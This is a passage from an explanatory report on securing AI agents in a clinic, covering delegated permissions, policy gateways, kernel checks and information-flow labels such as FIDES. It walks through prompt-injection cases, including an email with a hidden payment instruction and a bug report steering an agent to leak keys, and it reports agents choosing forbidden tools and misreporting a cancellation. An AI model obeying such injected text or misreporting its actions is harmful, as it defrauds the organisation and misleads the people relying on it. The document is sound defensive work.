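The scheduling agent now starts a sub-agent to message the 14 patients. The sub-agent should receive less authority than the scheduling agent, a narrowing that security engineers call *attenuation*. The clinic can work out how much authority to grant by treating each set of rights as a set of action-patient pairs.

| Source of the limit | Actions | Patients |
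|---|---|---|
| Clinician, C | Read record, prescribe, read appointment, change appointment, read phone number, send message | Her own 900 |
| Scheduling agent, G | Read record, read appointment, change appointment, read phone number, send message | All |
| This task, T | Read appointment, change appointment, read phone number, send message | The 14 with Friday appointments |
| Messaging sub-agent, M | Read phone number, send message | All |

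The clinician can take 6 actions for each of 900 patients, which gives her 5,400 rights. The agent acting for her has only those of her rights that it is also allowed to use. This excludes prescribing and leaves 5 actions for each patient, or 4,500 rights. The task limits the agent further, to 4 actions for each of 14 patients, or 56 rights. The sub-agent can take only 2 actions for each of those 14 patients, or 28 rights. It has no right to open a patient's record, so the database will block the request if a hidden instruction leads it to try. But the sub-agent could still send those 14 patients a false message.

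Almost all the narrowing comes from the task, so it matters who defines T. If the agent wrote its own list of patients, an injected instruction could add more patients to it. The clinician should select "Friday's appointments" on a form, and ordinary software should turn her choice into the list's 14 entries.

As Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents*, token exchange can record a chain of acting parties without ensuring that permissions shrink at each step. NIST's post describes another specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry the details of an authorisation along such a chain and help narrow that authorisation.

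Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting the issuer. They use HMAC, a keyed checksum that nobody can work backwards to recover the key. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier).

Whoever holds the token can add a restriction by using the latest checksum as the next key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "these 14 patients only")
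s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read phone numbers and send messages only").

The sub-agent receives the identifier, both restrictions and s₂. It can add restrictions, but it can't remove the second one without s₁. The service that checks the token recomputes the chain from K. This is fast and works offline, but every such service must have K or query one that does. The scheduling agent also has to add the restrictions itself, so a hijacked agent could pass on its own, less restricted token instead.

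### What happened when the model was assumed compromised

Muruaga's design assigns the narrowing to a gateway outside the model. A permission's scope has four parts: resources R, action types A, classes of data D and forbidden combinations of actions X. When someone with scope S₁ delegates to an agent whose role has scope S₂, the gateway computes

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

An agent that delegates authority can remove permissions or add prohibitions, but not the reverse. It also passes on what remains of its budgets, including the limits on further delegations and irreversible actions. If the scheduling agent has used four of its ten irreversible actions, its sub-agent has six left. Muruaga proves from these rules that the resources an agent can reach never increase along a delegation chain. They may stay the same, so the proof doesn't guarantee that any particular sub-agent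 has narrow permissions.

Separate lists of resources (R) and actions (A) are also less strict than the pairs in the clinic's table. An agent that may read records and change appointments has "records" on one list and "change" on the other, so the lists alone would let it change a record. Muruaga allows an optional map of which actions go with which resources, and the clinic should use it.

The gateway admits an action only if six conditions hold:

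1. The requester has a verifiable identity in the chain of delegation.
2. The action falls within the narrowed scope, completes no forbidden combination with earlier actions and stays within the budgets.
3. The request belongs to this task, this version of the policy and these parameters, so that nobody can reuse an old permission elsewhere.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
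5. The gateway can record the decision. If the log is unavailable, it refuses the action.
6. The action fits the purpose declared at the start of the session.

Muruaga then tested the gateway assuming the model was fully compromised, using 609 pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an attack. In every run, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model could resist the attack. No attempt to send data out succeeded, but 18 other attacks did.

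The 18 successes are 3.0% of 609. The paper's total of 1,218 runs counts every pair twice, once with the gateway and once without. The success rates for each type of attack imply that about 488 of the 609 attacks worked on the undefended agent, and 18 is 3.7% of 488.

Fourteen attacks succeeded because they used the same type of action as the user's own task. Twelve created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment. The declared purpose allowed write actions, and the gateway didn't distinguish the attacker's from the user's. In the other four cases, the agent deleted a file after reading something, a combination the rules did not forbid.

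The overall attack success rate of 3.0% understates the risk for the clinic's scheduling agent, whose main job is writing to a calendar. Calendar attacks succeeded in 12 of 40 pairs, or 30%. Limiting the agent to 14 named appointments would help, as would checking the content of each call.

Muruaga considers neither cause a core limitation of the design, but the second shows how much the design depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data-theft attacks from 0% to 39.9%. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks succeeded, because they needed only one permitted action.

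The gateway also made agents less useful. In a separate test on 949 pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person granted those approvals. All the benchmarks were synthetic, and the main attack test didn't include an attacker who adapts or spreads malicious calls over many turns. In Muruaga's adaptive tests, an attack could succeed by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the gateway tracks combinations only within a session.

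### Where NIST's agent identity project stands

If the clinic buys each of these parts from a different supplier, they may not work together. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, is planning a project on this problem for agents. In a February 2026 concept paper for the project, Booth and colleagues asked how to handle delegation on behalf of a person, how to revoke an agent's keys, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. They limited the initial work to agents inside organisations and excluded outside agents from untrusted sources.

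Comments closed on 2 April. There were more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session scheduled for 10 November. The August post drew on these responses. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which apply to both people's and agents' tokens.

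The ten design tenets followed on 27 October. Biometric Update reports that they cover both consumer and enterprise uses, a wider scope than the concept paper's. According to the tenets, no single measure solves the confused deputy problem. They call for combining delegation, least privilege, a separate policy and deterministic access decisions.

NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still soliciting comments, which the centre now takes on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The centre has published a summary of the responses on a new online hub. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with example implementations. Until that guide appears, organisations have NIST's principles and separate standards, but no agent identity system that NIST has built and tested for them to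 copy.

### Identity without tracking

Reliable identities also make people easier to track. If the record system, the payroll site and the staff counselling service all list a nurse as employee 4471, anyone with access to their logs can combine the entries into one history of her activity. Her agents' actions become part of that history if their tokens carry the same number.

The clinic can avoid this by giving each service a different pseudonym for her. For example, its identity server could compute

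pseudonym = HMAC(K, employee number and service name),

where K is a secret key that only the server has. Payroll would always see the same pseudonym for her, so it could keep her settings and notice repeated misuse. The counselling service would see a different one, and the two couldn't match her by identifier. OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, already supports identifiers of this kind. They don't help if both services also receive her email address, and unusual login times or a shared device may still give her away.

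Pseudonyms slow accountability but don't prevent it. If payroll finds misuse, it has to look up the person behind the pseudonym through the identity server, and the clinic can require two people to approve the disclosure. The clinic can revoke her access everywhere by closing her account at the identity server, though tokens already issued will work until they expire. A single service can block only the pseudonym it sees, so she could keep using other services until it reports the problem. Because the identity server can still connect all her pseudonyms, attackers may target it and managers may be tempted to misuse it.

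The same method works when an agent uses an outside service. A laboratory's booking system needs to confirm that the clinic has authorised the agent to book a test, but it doesn't need the name of the clinician who asked. The clinic can give the agent a pseudonym for that laboratory and keep the record linking it to the clinician, so the laboratory can trace the booking only as far as the clinic. SpruceID, a digital identity company, argues that every action by an agent should trace back to a responsible party. Using a pseudonym is compatible with this because the clinic can still trace the booking to the clinician.

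Anonymous credentials go further and prevent even the issuer from tracking a person. David Chaum proposed the idea in the 1980s, and Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a practical scheme in 2001. The clinic signs a credential stating that its holder is a current employee. When the nurse uses the counselling service, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a validly signed credential without revealing her name or the signature. Each proof looks different, so the service can't link two visits, and the clinic can't identify her even if it sees the proof. The statement must apply to enough people, because a proof that the holder is a paediatric surgeon identifies her if the clinic has only one.

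If credentials hide their holders' names, there may be nobody to hold responsible when someone abuses the service. The service also can't tell whether ten visits were made with ten employees' credentials or with one that an employee lent out. This would also matter to a company whose customers might pool accounts to copy its model. A scheme can limit how often each credential works, or let a designated authority uncover the holder's name. Uncovering names restores accountability, but employees then have to trust the authority not to misuse its power.

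Revocation is also harder, because the proofs don't reveal serial numbers that could be checked against a published list of cancelled credentials. The clinic can issue credentials that expire after a week, which leaves a dismissed employee with up to a week of access. Or it can require each proof to show that the credential is still on a list of valid ones, without revealing which entry it is. That allows faster cancellation, but it takes more computation, and phones must keep up with changes to the list.

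The clinic should therefore reserve anonymous credentials for services where it can tolerate some abuse, such as counselling or a drug reference library. It must be able to identify anyone who has opened a patient's record, written a prescription or made a payment.

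## Checking every action against written rules

Identities and narrow permissions don't stop every attack. Most of the attacks that got past Muruaga's gateway used a type of action the agent was allowed to take, such as adding a calendar event. To stop these, the clinic has to check the details of each request, such as whose record it would open or how much money it would move.

*Attribute-based access control* checks each action against rules about the attributes of the requester, the action, the resource and the circumstances. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for AI agents. Its rules can refer to the agent's identity and role, the kind of tool, the values the agent has filled in (the arguments), the target address and earlier events in the session. A rule can allow a call, deny it or send it to a person for review. Developers add about ten lines of code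 to an existing agent, and a central server makes the decisions. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works. The code that enforces the server's decisions runs beside the agent's own software, so it can't stop a call that reaches the tool by another route.

### Three rules for the clinic

The clinic's rules for reading, paying and sending could look like this:

```
Refuse every request that no rule below allows.

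READ   open_record(patient)
  allow if  the requester is a clinician, or an agent acting for one
       and  the patient is on that clinician's list for today
       and  the clinician and her agents have opened
            fewer than 60 records today

PAY    pay(supplier, invoice, amount)
  allow if  the requester is a payments clerk or the accounts agent
       and  the supplier is in the clinic's register
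       and  the invoice is unpaid and for exactly this amount
       and  0 < amount <= €5,000
       and  this supplier's total for the last 7 days
            + amount <= €10,000
       and  today's total for all suppliers + amount <= €40,000

SEND   send_text(patient, appointment, template)
  allow if  the requester is the messaging agent
       and  the patient and appointment are on this task's list
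       and  the template is one of the clinic's approved texts
       and  the patient has had fewer than 2 texts today
```

The first line makes refusal the default. A request to delete a record matches none of the three rules, so the gateway refuses it even though nobody wrote a rule against deletion.

Much of the protection comes from limiting which arguments each action accepts. `pay` has no field for an account number, because the gateway takes the number from the supplier register. A forged invoice therefore can't redirect the money. `send_text` has no field for free text, so a hidden instruction can't make the agent put a test result in the message.

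The running totals limit the loss when a fraudster splits a large sum into ten invoices for €4,900. The gateway allows two payments, totalling €9,800, and refuses the third. If he has registered ten false suppliers, the daily total stops him after eight payments, or €39,200. That is still a serious loss, so adding a supplier needs its own rule. The condition 0 < amount is also needed because a negative payment would lower the totals and allow more spending.

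The gateway can also get totals wrong if it handles two requests at once. Suppose a supplier has already received €4,900 this week and two more payments of €4,900 arrive together. If the gateway checks both before recording either, each seems to bring the total to €9,800, and the supplier receives €14,700 in all. The gateway has to reserve the first amount before it checks the second.

The gateway needs only the appointment list, the supplier register, the task's list and a few counters to apply all three rules. The record limit covers a clinician and her agents together, so she can't get round it by starting more agents.

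### Four places to put the check

| Where the check sits | What it can use | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| When a server lists its tools for the model | The agent's identity and role | Misuse of a tool the agent needs |
| When the agent calls a tool | The arguments, the clinic's databases, counters | Actions by a program that the tool starts |
| In the operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Harmful meaning in a permitted file; changes inside a remote service |
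| At the network edge | Destination and volume of traffic | Data sent through a permitted destination |

The three clinic rules belong at the tool call, where the gateway has the patient's identifier and the amount. Filtering the tool list beforehand hides irrelevant tools from the model. The operating-system check matters mainly for agents that can run programs. At the network edge, the clinic can block all but a short list of addresses, but an agent may still be able to get around the block through a shared service on that list.

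### Why instructions to the model are not enough

Telling the model which tools it may use would be simpler. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested this with a registry of 507 tools and 200 tasks, each designed to tempt an agent to use a tool outside its field. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

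Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, they received both permitted and forbidden tools, with no guidance. In the second, they also received a list of the permitted tools and an instruction to use no others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools, so the models received only the permitted ones. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

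| Model | No guidance | Written instruction | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In the first column's tests, nobody had told the models which tools were forbidden, so the high rates there don't measure disobedience, though the abstract presents them that way. Only the second column measures how well the models followed instructions. Uppala also forced the models to call a tool every time, so they couldn't refuse a suspicious request. All three models are fairly small, and a stronger one might do better. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would break its instructions, but they show that an explicit ban failed with every model tested and that its effect varied widely between them.

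The zero in the last column follows from the design, because a model can't choose a tool that the proxy has removed. The proxy checks again when the agent makes a call, in case the model invents a tool name or picks one up from injected text. This protection depends on an honest token issuer and an uncorrupted tool registry. The proxy's rules cover whole areas, such as payments or messaging, so an agent with access to payments could still refund the wrong customer. This is why the clinic's PAY rule has to check arguments too.

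The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per listing on a single machine, and 99% of requests took less than 4.5 milliseconds. Uppala also ran 140 legitimate tasks with and without the filter. With the filter, the completion rate rose from 73.6% to 82.1% for Llama and from 16.4% to 18.6% for Haiku, but fell from 59.3% to 48.6% for Qwen. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls that the models attempted, so Qwen's decline came from how it responded to the shorter list. The clinic should repeat its ordinary tasks with the filter on before relying on the agent.

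### Permitted tools and forbidden results

An agent can also use a permitted tool to do something the organisation's policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this in a simulated airline. The airline's cancellation tool will cancel any valid booking, even if policy says the passenger can't cancel. The tool reports no error, and the agent may tell the customer that the cancellation went well. Of the failures observed with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, 78% left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

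Four "gates", short pieces of ordinary code, ran before the agent changed anything. Each gate read the proposed call and the current database, then either let the call through or rejected it with a reason. The four gates checked whether a booking qualified for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the agent was trying to change the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it.

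The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with three times as many runs. Blocking a wrong change kept the database intact and gave the agent a chance to find a permitted solution. The agent also became more consistent. The estimated chance that it would get the same task right five times in a row, averaged over the tasks, rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test.

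In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The agents handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. The gate checks the booking database, so the customer's story doesn't affect it. Similarly, the clinic's PAY rule isn't affected by a caller who insists that somebody has already approved an invoice.

The gates differed greatly in accuracy. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were right, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. Removing the baggage gate from a larger set of five gates improved the results. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same set of tasks, so the gains might be smaller on tasks they hadn't used.

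Gates did not help in a simulated shop whose tools already checked their own conditions. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. That difference could be chance, although a mistake in the gates also blocked some corrected requests. If the clinic controls the payment software, it can build the PAY limits into the payment function, so that they also apply to staff who use it directly.

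A rejection doesn't show an agent how to finish the job. In one airline task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues also made their gates "fail open", so a call goes ahead if the gate crashes. This avoids false rejections in an experiment, but it would be a poor choice for payments, because an attacker who could crash the gate could send any amount.

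### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

The PAY totals depend on earlier payments, while other rules depend on where a file's contents came from. *Tether* handles a case in which an agent uploads an ordinary status report to an outside site, then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. A rule based only on the command would treat both uploads the same way.

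Tether's rule allows an upload only if the file is labeled "Public". A file's label changes with its contents, so copying the inventory into the report changes the report's label to "Sensitive" and the second upload fails. The rule still blocks the upload if the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files.

The system determines a command's effects by running it rather than by analyzing its text. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back outgoing network requests, and records the system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. It infers from these calls which files the command read, copied or sent. If the rules allow everything the command did, the system makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

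The researchers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether stopped all 344 attacks and interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Auto Mode, a monitor in Claude Code that uses a language model to judge commands, stopped 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Auto Mode was given Tether's rules in writing, it interrupted fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also stopped fewer attacks (89.2%). Neither version of Auto Mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

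The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. It excludes background processes, database operations and attacks that depend on the meaning of the content, such as harmful code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a language model to inspect the content. They also refined their rules using benchmark runs, so a new set of attacks would be a harder test.

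Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't called for, and the researchers consider those refusals correct. Another 17 came from broad searches that opened a secret file in passing, after which Tether treated the agent as having read it. The researchers say the tracing tool slowed their experiments significantly, but they give no figure for the delay.

### Checks in the operating system

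A gateway that checks tool calls may receive only "run this script". The script can then open files, start other programs and make connections without making another tool call for the gateway to check. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs there. The rules apply to every program the agent starts, directly or through a script.

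One ActPlane rule stops an agent from committing code (saving a version to the project's history) unless the tests have passed since the agent last changed the source files. A clinic could use a rule to stop any program started by its server-maintenance agent from deleting files in the backup folder. ActPlane can block an operation before it happens, end the program after it attempts the operation, or only notify the agent. It also reports which rule applied and what the agent should do instead.

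Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules with 190 recorded runs, of which 114 broke a rule and 76 complied. Some violations were direct, while others were hidden inside scripts or behind harmless-looking commands. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three methods that worked at the level of tool calls detected 34–40% overall and almost none of the hidden ones.

The agent corrected itself in 86 of the 114 runs that broke a rule when the checks included explanations, compared with 27 when the same checks gave only a generic error message. The version with explanations also wrongly interrupted 18 of the 76 compliant runs, 17 of them because the rules were too broad.

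In a separate test with 361 workplace tasks, an unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane prevented 78 of these, or 74%. Most of the other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents or changes inside a remote service, which the kernel checks couldn't assess. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it, so it would disrupt some legitimate work.

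Checking the rules added little delay. With 32 rules, replaying an agent's work took 1.9% longer, and building the Linux kernel, a much heavier job, took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. Opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58, which hardly matters when the model takes several seconds to respond.

### Fixed rules or scores from a language model

A language model could also make the access decision itself. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, built a policy decision point from nine AI agents, all running on the same Llama 3.1 model with different instructions. A coordinating agent first consults agents for identity, certificates and threats, and any of these can refuse the request. If none does, it consults others about matters such as the device's condition, recent activity and the data access policy. Each agent i gives a trust score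 sᵢ and a confidence cᵢ, both between 0 and 1. The system computes

T = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

and grants access if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network. Roy and colleagues use 0.70 for an area of low sensitivity and 0.85 for one of high sensitivity.

Averaging scores can allow a request that a policy forbids. In their worked example, four agents with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95 all give a score of 1, so the confidence-weighted average T is 1. If the agent responsible for the data access policy, with a confidence of 0.95, instead gives 0 because the policy forbids the request, T falls to 2.35 / 3.30 = 0.71, which is still enough for access to the low-sensitivity area. The clinic's rules join their conditions with "and", so a request is refused if any condition fails.

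Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 synthetic requests, half of which it should have refused. It was right in 95.0% of cases, wrongly granting 3 requests and refusing 5. Fixed rules based on the same policies made no mistakes and took 0.0007 seconds per request. The agents took 45.67 seconds when only the first group ran and 134.32 seconds when both did. Both groups must run before a request is granted, so legitimate users wait longest. A nurse who opened 30 records in a day would spend 67 minutes waiting. The system ran without a graphics processor, and better hardware should reduce the delay, but Roy and colleagues conclude that the prototype can't support real-time enforcement.

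The comparison favoured fixed rules in one respect, because the bad requests had problems that a rule can check directly, such as failed logins, outdated software or duplicate sessions. Roy and colleagues argue that AI agents have other advantages because they can assess a new kind of threat before anyone has written a rule for it, take account of a changed policy document without new code, and explain their decisions in ordinary language. The first advantage would matter most, but the 160 requests didn't test it.

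An explanation also isn't enough for an audit. The system records each agent's reasons and the policy rule it retrieved, which helps an administrator follow the decision. An auditor can confirm a fixed rule's result by running the rule again on the same facts, but Roy and colleagues didn't measure whether their system gives the same answer to the same request each time. They also didn't test prompt injection. Details of the request and the retrieved policies go straight into the agents' prompts, so an attacker who can write in either place may be able to influence the decision.

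Scoring also uses far more personal data. Depending on the request, the agents may use login history, earlier trust scores, network traffic, device condition and records of past access. The READ rule needs only today's patient list and one counter to decide whether a nurse may open a file.

A language model is more useful after the fixed rules have run, for questions that depend on meaning, such as whether a reply to a patient is safe to send. The clinic should let the model hold back an action that the rules allow, but never let it approve one that they forbid.

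### How rules fail and how to notice

General-purpose shells (command lines) cause much of the trouble, because permission to use one allows thousands of different actions. A list of forbidden commands won't cover every script or combination. One warning sign is a single "run" request in the gateway log alongside dozens of opened files and new connections in the operating-system log. If narrow tools can't replace the shell, the clinic should also place checks in the operating system.

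Permitted commands can also have side effects, like the `ping` lookup that could carry stolen keys out. A rule that names one program can miss a different program that does the same thing. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a custom version of Git, the tool that saves code versions, would escape a rule written for the standard one. Rules about effects, such as changing a protected folder or connecting to an unapproved address, are safer. File changes or network traffic with no matching entry in the gateway's log suggest that a rule has missed a side effect.

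When a rule is too broad, staff keep overturning its refusals or agents keep repeating the same blocked request. The clinic should count refusals for each rule and check a sample, since a good overall result can hide a problem like the baggage gate. Rules that are too narrow are harder to notice because they produce no refusals. If a rule has never blocked anything, the clinic can test it with a harmless request that it should block.

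A language model can write rules quickly, but the rules still need checking. Zheng and colleagues had a model translate 607 written policies into ActPlane rules. Every rule compiled within two attempts, at an average cost of $0.028. A rule that compiles may still express the wrong policy, and overly broad rules caused 17 false alarms. The researchers also gave the model evidence of 28 violations it had failed to handle. After one revision, the rules handled 26 of them.

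Tether also used a language model to draft its rules, but checked the drafts with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The researchers stated properties that had to hold after any sequence of permitted actions, for example that secret data never reaches an outside computer. A language model could propose the proof, and Lean would reject it if a step was wrong. This doesn't help if people state the wrong property, or if the system misreads what a command did.

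ActPlane lets an agent add rules while it works, but the kernel rejects any change that would weaken the rules the agent started with. The clinic could let its agents restrict themselves in the same way. A rule that permits something new, such as a larger payment, should take effect only when the payments manager approves it.

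## Controlling where data can go after it has been read

The clinic's READ rule controls whether an agent may open a patient's record, but not what the agent does with the record afterwards. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes access control as a gate with only two outcomes, yes and no. In its example, an agent needs a secret key to upload software to one server. The agent can't do the work without the key, but once it has the key, it can also send it anywhere else it can reach.

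The Clean and Exposed automaton handled this problem by blocking every external message once the agent had opened any record. *Information-flow control* allows finer decisions. The system labels data with its source and permitted readers, carries those labels over to anything produced from the data, and checks them before each action. The agent can then send a summary of a record to a colleague who already has access to that record, but not to an insurer without access.

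### Labels, joins and two rules

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is T (trusted) if only people the clinic trusts could have written the data, and U (untrusted) otherwise. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the *join* of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both originals. For integrity, one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted:

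T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U.

For confidentiality, only people who may read both inputs may read the result, so the join is the intersection of the two sets of permitted readers. Researchers call a set of labels ordered this way a lattice, though strictly the method needs only the joins.

Before each tool call, the gateway applies one or both of two rules, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call "trusted action" and "permitted flow":

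- Trusted action: allow the call only if the agent chose it in a context labelled T. The rule can also require particular arguments, such as the payee, to be T.
- Permitted flow: allow the agent to send data d to a group of recipients R only if R ⊆ readers(d), meaning that every recipient may already read d.

Suppose nurse A and doctors B and C may read a patient's examination note, while B, C and psychologist D may read the therapy note. An agent opens both and writes a summary. The summary's readers are

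{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The agent can send the summary to B, C or both. The gateway blocks any attempt to send it to A, because A isn't allowed to read the therapy note. This applies even if the summary mentions only blood pressure, because the gateway compares names and doesn't check the text.

This protects against ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post for developers, describes an employee, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has emailed to ask about them. The agent reads both emails before drafting a reply, so only someone allowed to read both may read the draft. That leaves only Alex ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), and the agent can't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on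 her email, the agent could have sent it.

### How an injected instruction fails

Suppose the clinic's finance manager asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails from suppliers. One email contains a hidden instruction to pay €4,000 to a supplier already on the register.

1. The manager's request is trusted, so the agent's context starts as T.
2. The agent opens the emails. They came from outside, so they are labelled U, and the context becomes T ⊔ U = U.
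3. The model follows the hidden line and proposes the payment.
4. The payment tool requires a trusted action. The context is U, so the gateway refuses.

The outcome is the same whether or not the model recognises the attack. On its own, the permitted-flow rule would stop an injected instruction to email a patient's letter to an outsider, but it would not have stopped this payment, because no protected data leaves the clinic.

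The gateway may intervene only after a hijacked agent has read private data. In Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), an attacker uses a bug report to tell a programming agent to read a file of secret keys and publish it as a comment. The gateway lets the agent read the file, which marks the context as private, and then blocks the comment, so the keys stay inside the organisation.

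The trusted-action rule also blocks legitimate work. After the clinic's agent reads one outside email, it can't pay a genuine invoice for the rest of the session. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Adding label checks to a simple agent running on GPT-4o reduced the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of workplace-chat tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

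### FIDES: planning without reading

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to recover some of these tasks. It separates the planning model, which chooses actions, from the untrusted text. This works because many tasks require an agent to move text around without acting on its contents.

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to check her latest three emails and add any meeting request to her calendar. FIDES would handle the task as follows:

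1. The agent fetches the emails. Their text would turn the context from T to U, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, such as `#emails_0`. It doesn't hide data whose label is no stricter than the context's.
2. The planning model sends the variable to a *quarantined model*, a second language model that has no tools, and asks whether the emails contain a meeting request. The software restricts the answer to yes or no.
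3. The answer goes into another variable, which the planning model inspects. An attacker may have influenced the answer, but one bit has no room for an instruction.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a third variable.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool and passes it that variable by name. FIDES fills in the contents without showing them to the planning model.

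A hidden instruction could still produce a false answer or date. It couldn't make the planning model delete a file, because that model never reads the instruction. The calendar's rule determines whether it accepts the untrusted date.

The planning model may also inspect a whole email instead of asking a narrow question. If it does, the context becomes untrusted (U), and the agent inevitably loses access to every tool that requires a trusted action.

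### What FIDES achieved and which tasks it lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, and averaged results over five runs. Without any defence, the simple agent on GPT-4o carried out 152 attacks. Hiding text in variables reduced the number to 21 with the label checks off, and to zero with them on.

The researchers reached the count of zero by inspecting and rejecting three successes that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded. They also don't try to prevent attacks that change only the wording of a reply, such as an instruction to recommend a particular hotel. A clinic would have to worry about the medical equivalent. The labels were also unusually well placed, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. An organisation labelling its own data doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

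The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, using OpenAI's o1, the stronger of the two models tested.

| Task area | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Workplace chat | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

FIDES completed an average of 61% of tasks across the four areas, compared with 44% for the simple agent under the same checks and 84% for the unprotected one. It therefore recovered less than half of the drop the checks had caused. With GPT-4o the gain was smaller, from 42% to 50%, partly because that model confused variable names and made unnecessary calls.

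Other failures were an intended result of the checks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment or update the customer's details. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the checks block the payment. A better model would not fix this, because a task to obey an untrusted document looks exactly like a prompt injection. The researchers classified about 43% of the banking and chat tasks as ones where the right steps depend on the content of the data, compared with only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. A clinic can expect labels to suit appointment reminders better than requests to "follow the instructions in this letter".

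An action can pass the checks and still not be sensible. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, but the dates and amounts were visible and trusted. The agent decided a large amount looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The gateway allowed the change because no untrusted data had influenced the decision.

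Kolluri and colleagues later told the planning model which labels and rules applied, so that it could avoid opening variables needlessly. With the o3-mini model, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without human approval rose from 50.1% under FIDES to 59.1%. Their agent can also ask a person to endorse untrusted data, which reduces the number of approvals. On WASP, a set of browser tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, the agent stopped every attack and needed no approvals. Those tasks involved only upvoting or commenting on a post, so the agent never needed to read what strangers had written.

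In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. That version treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If the clinic forgot to label its email reader, the trusted-action rule would accept instructions from any stranger's email. It is safer to treat unlabelled data by default as untrusted and closed to everyone outside the task. *APPA* (2026), a similar system, is designed so that any action it allows with some labels missing would also be allowed if every label were present.

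### What the labels require and what they reveal

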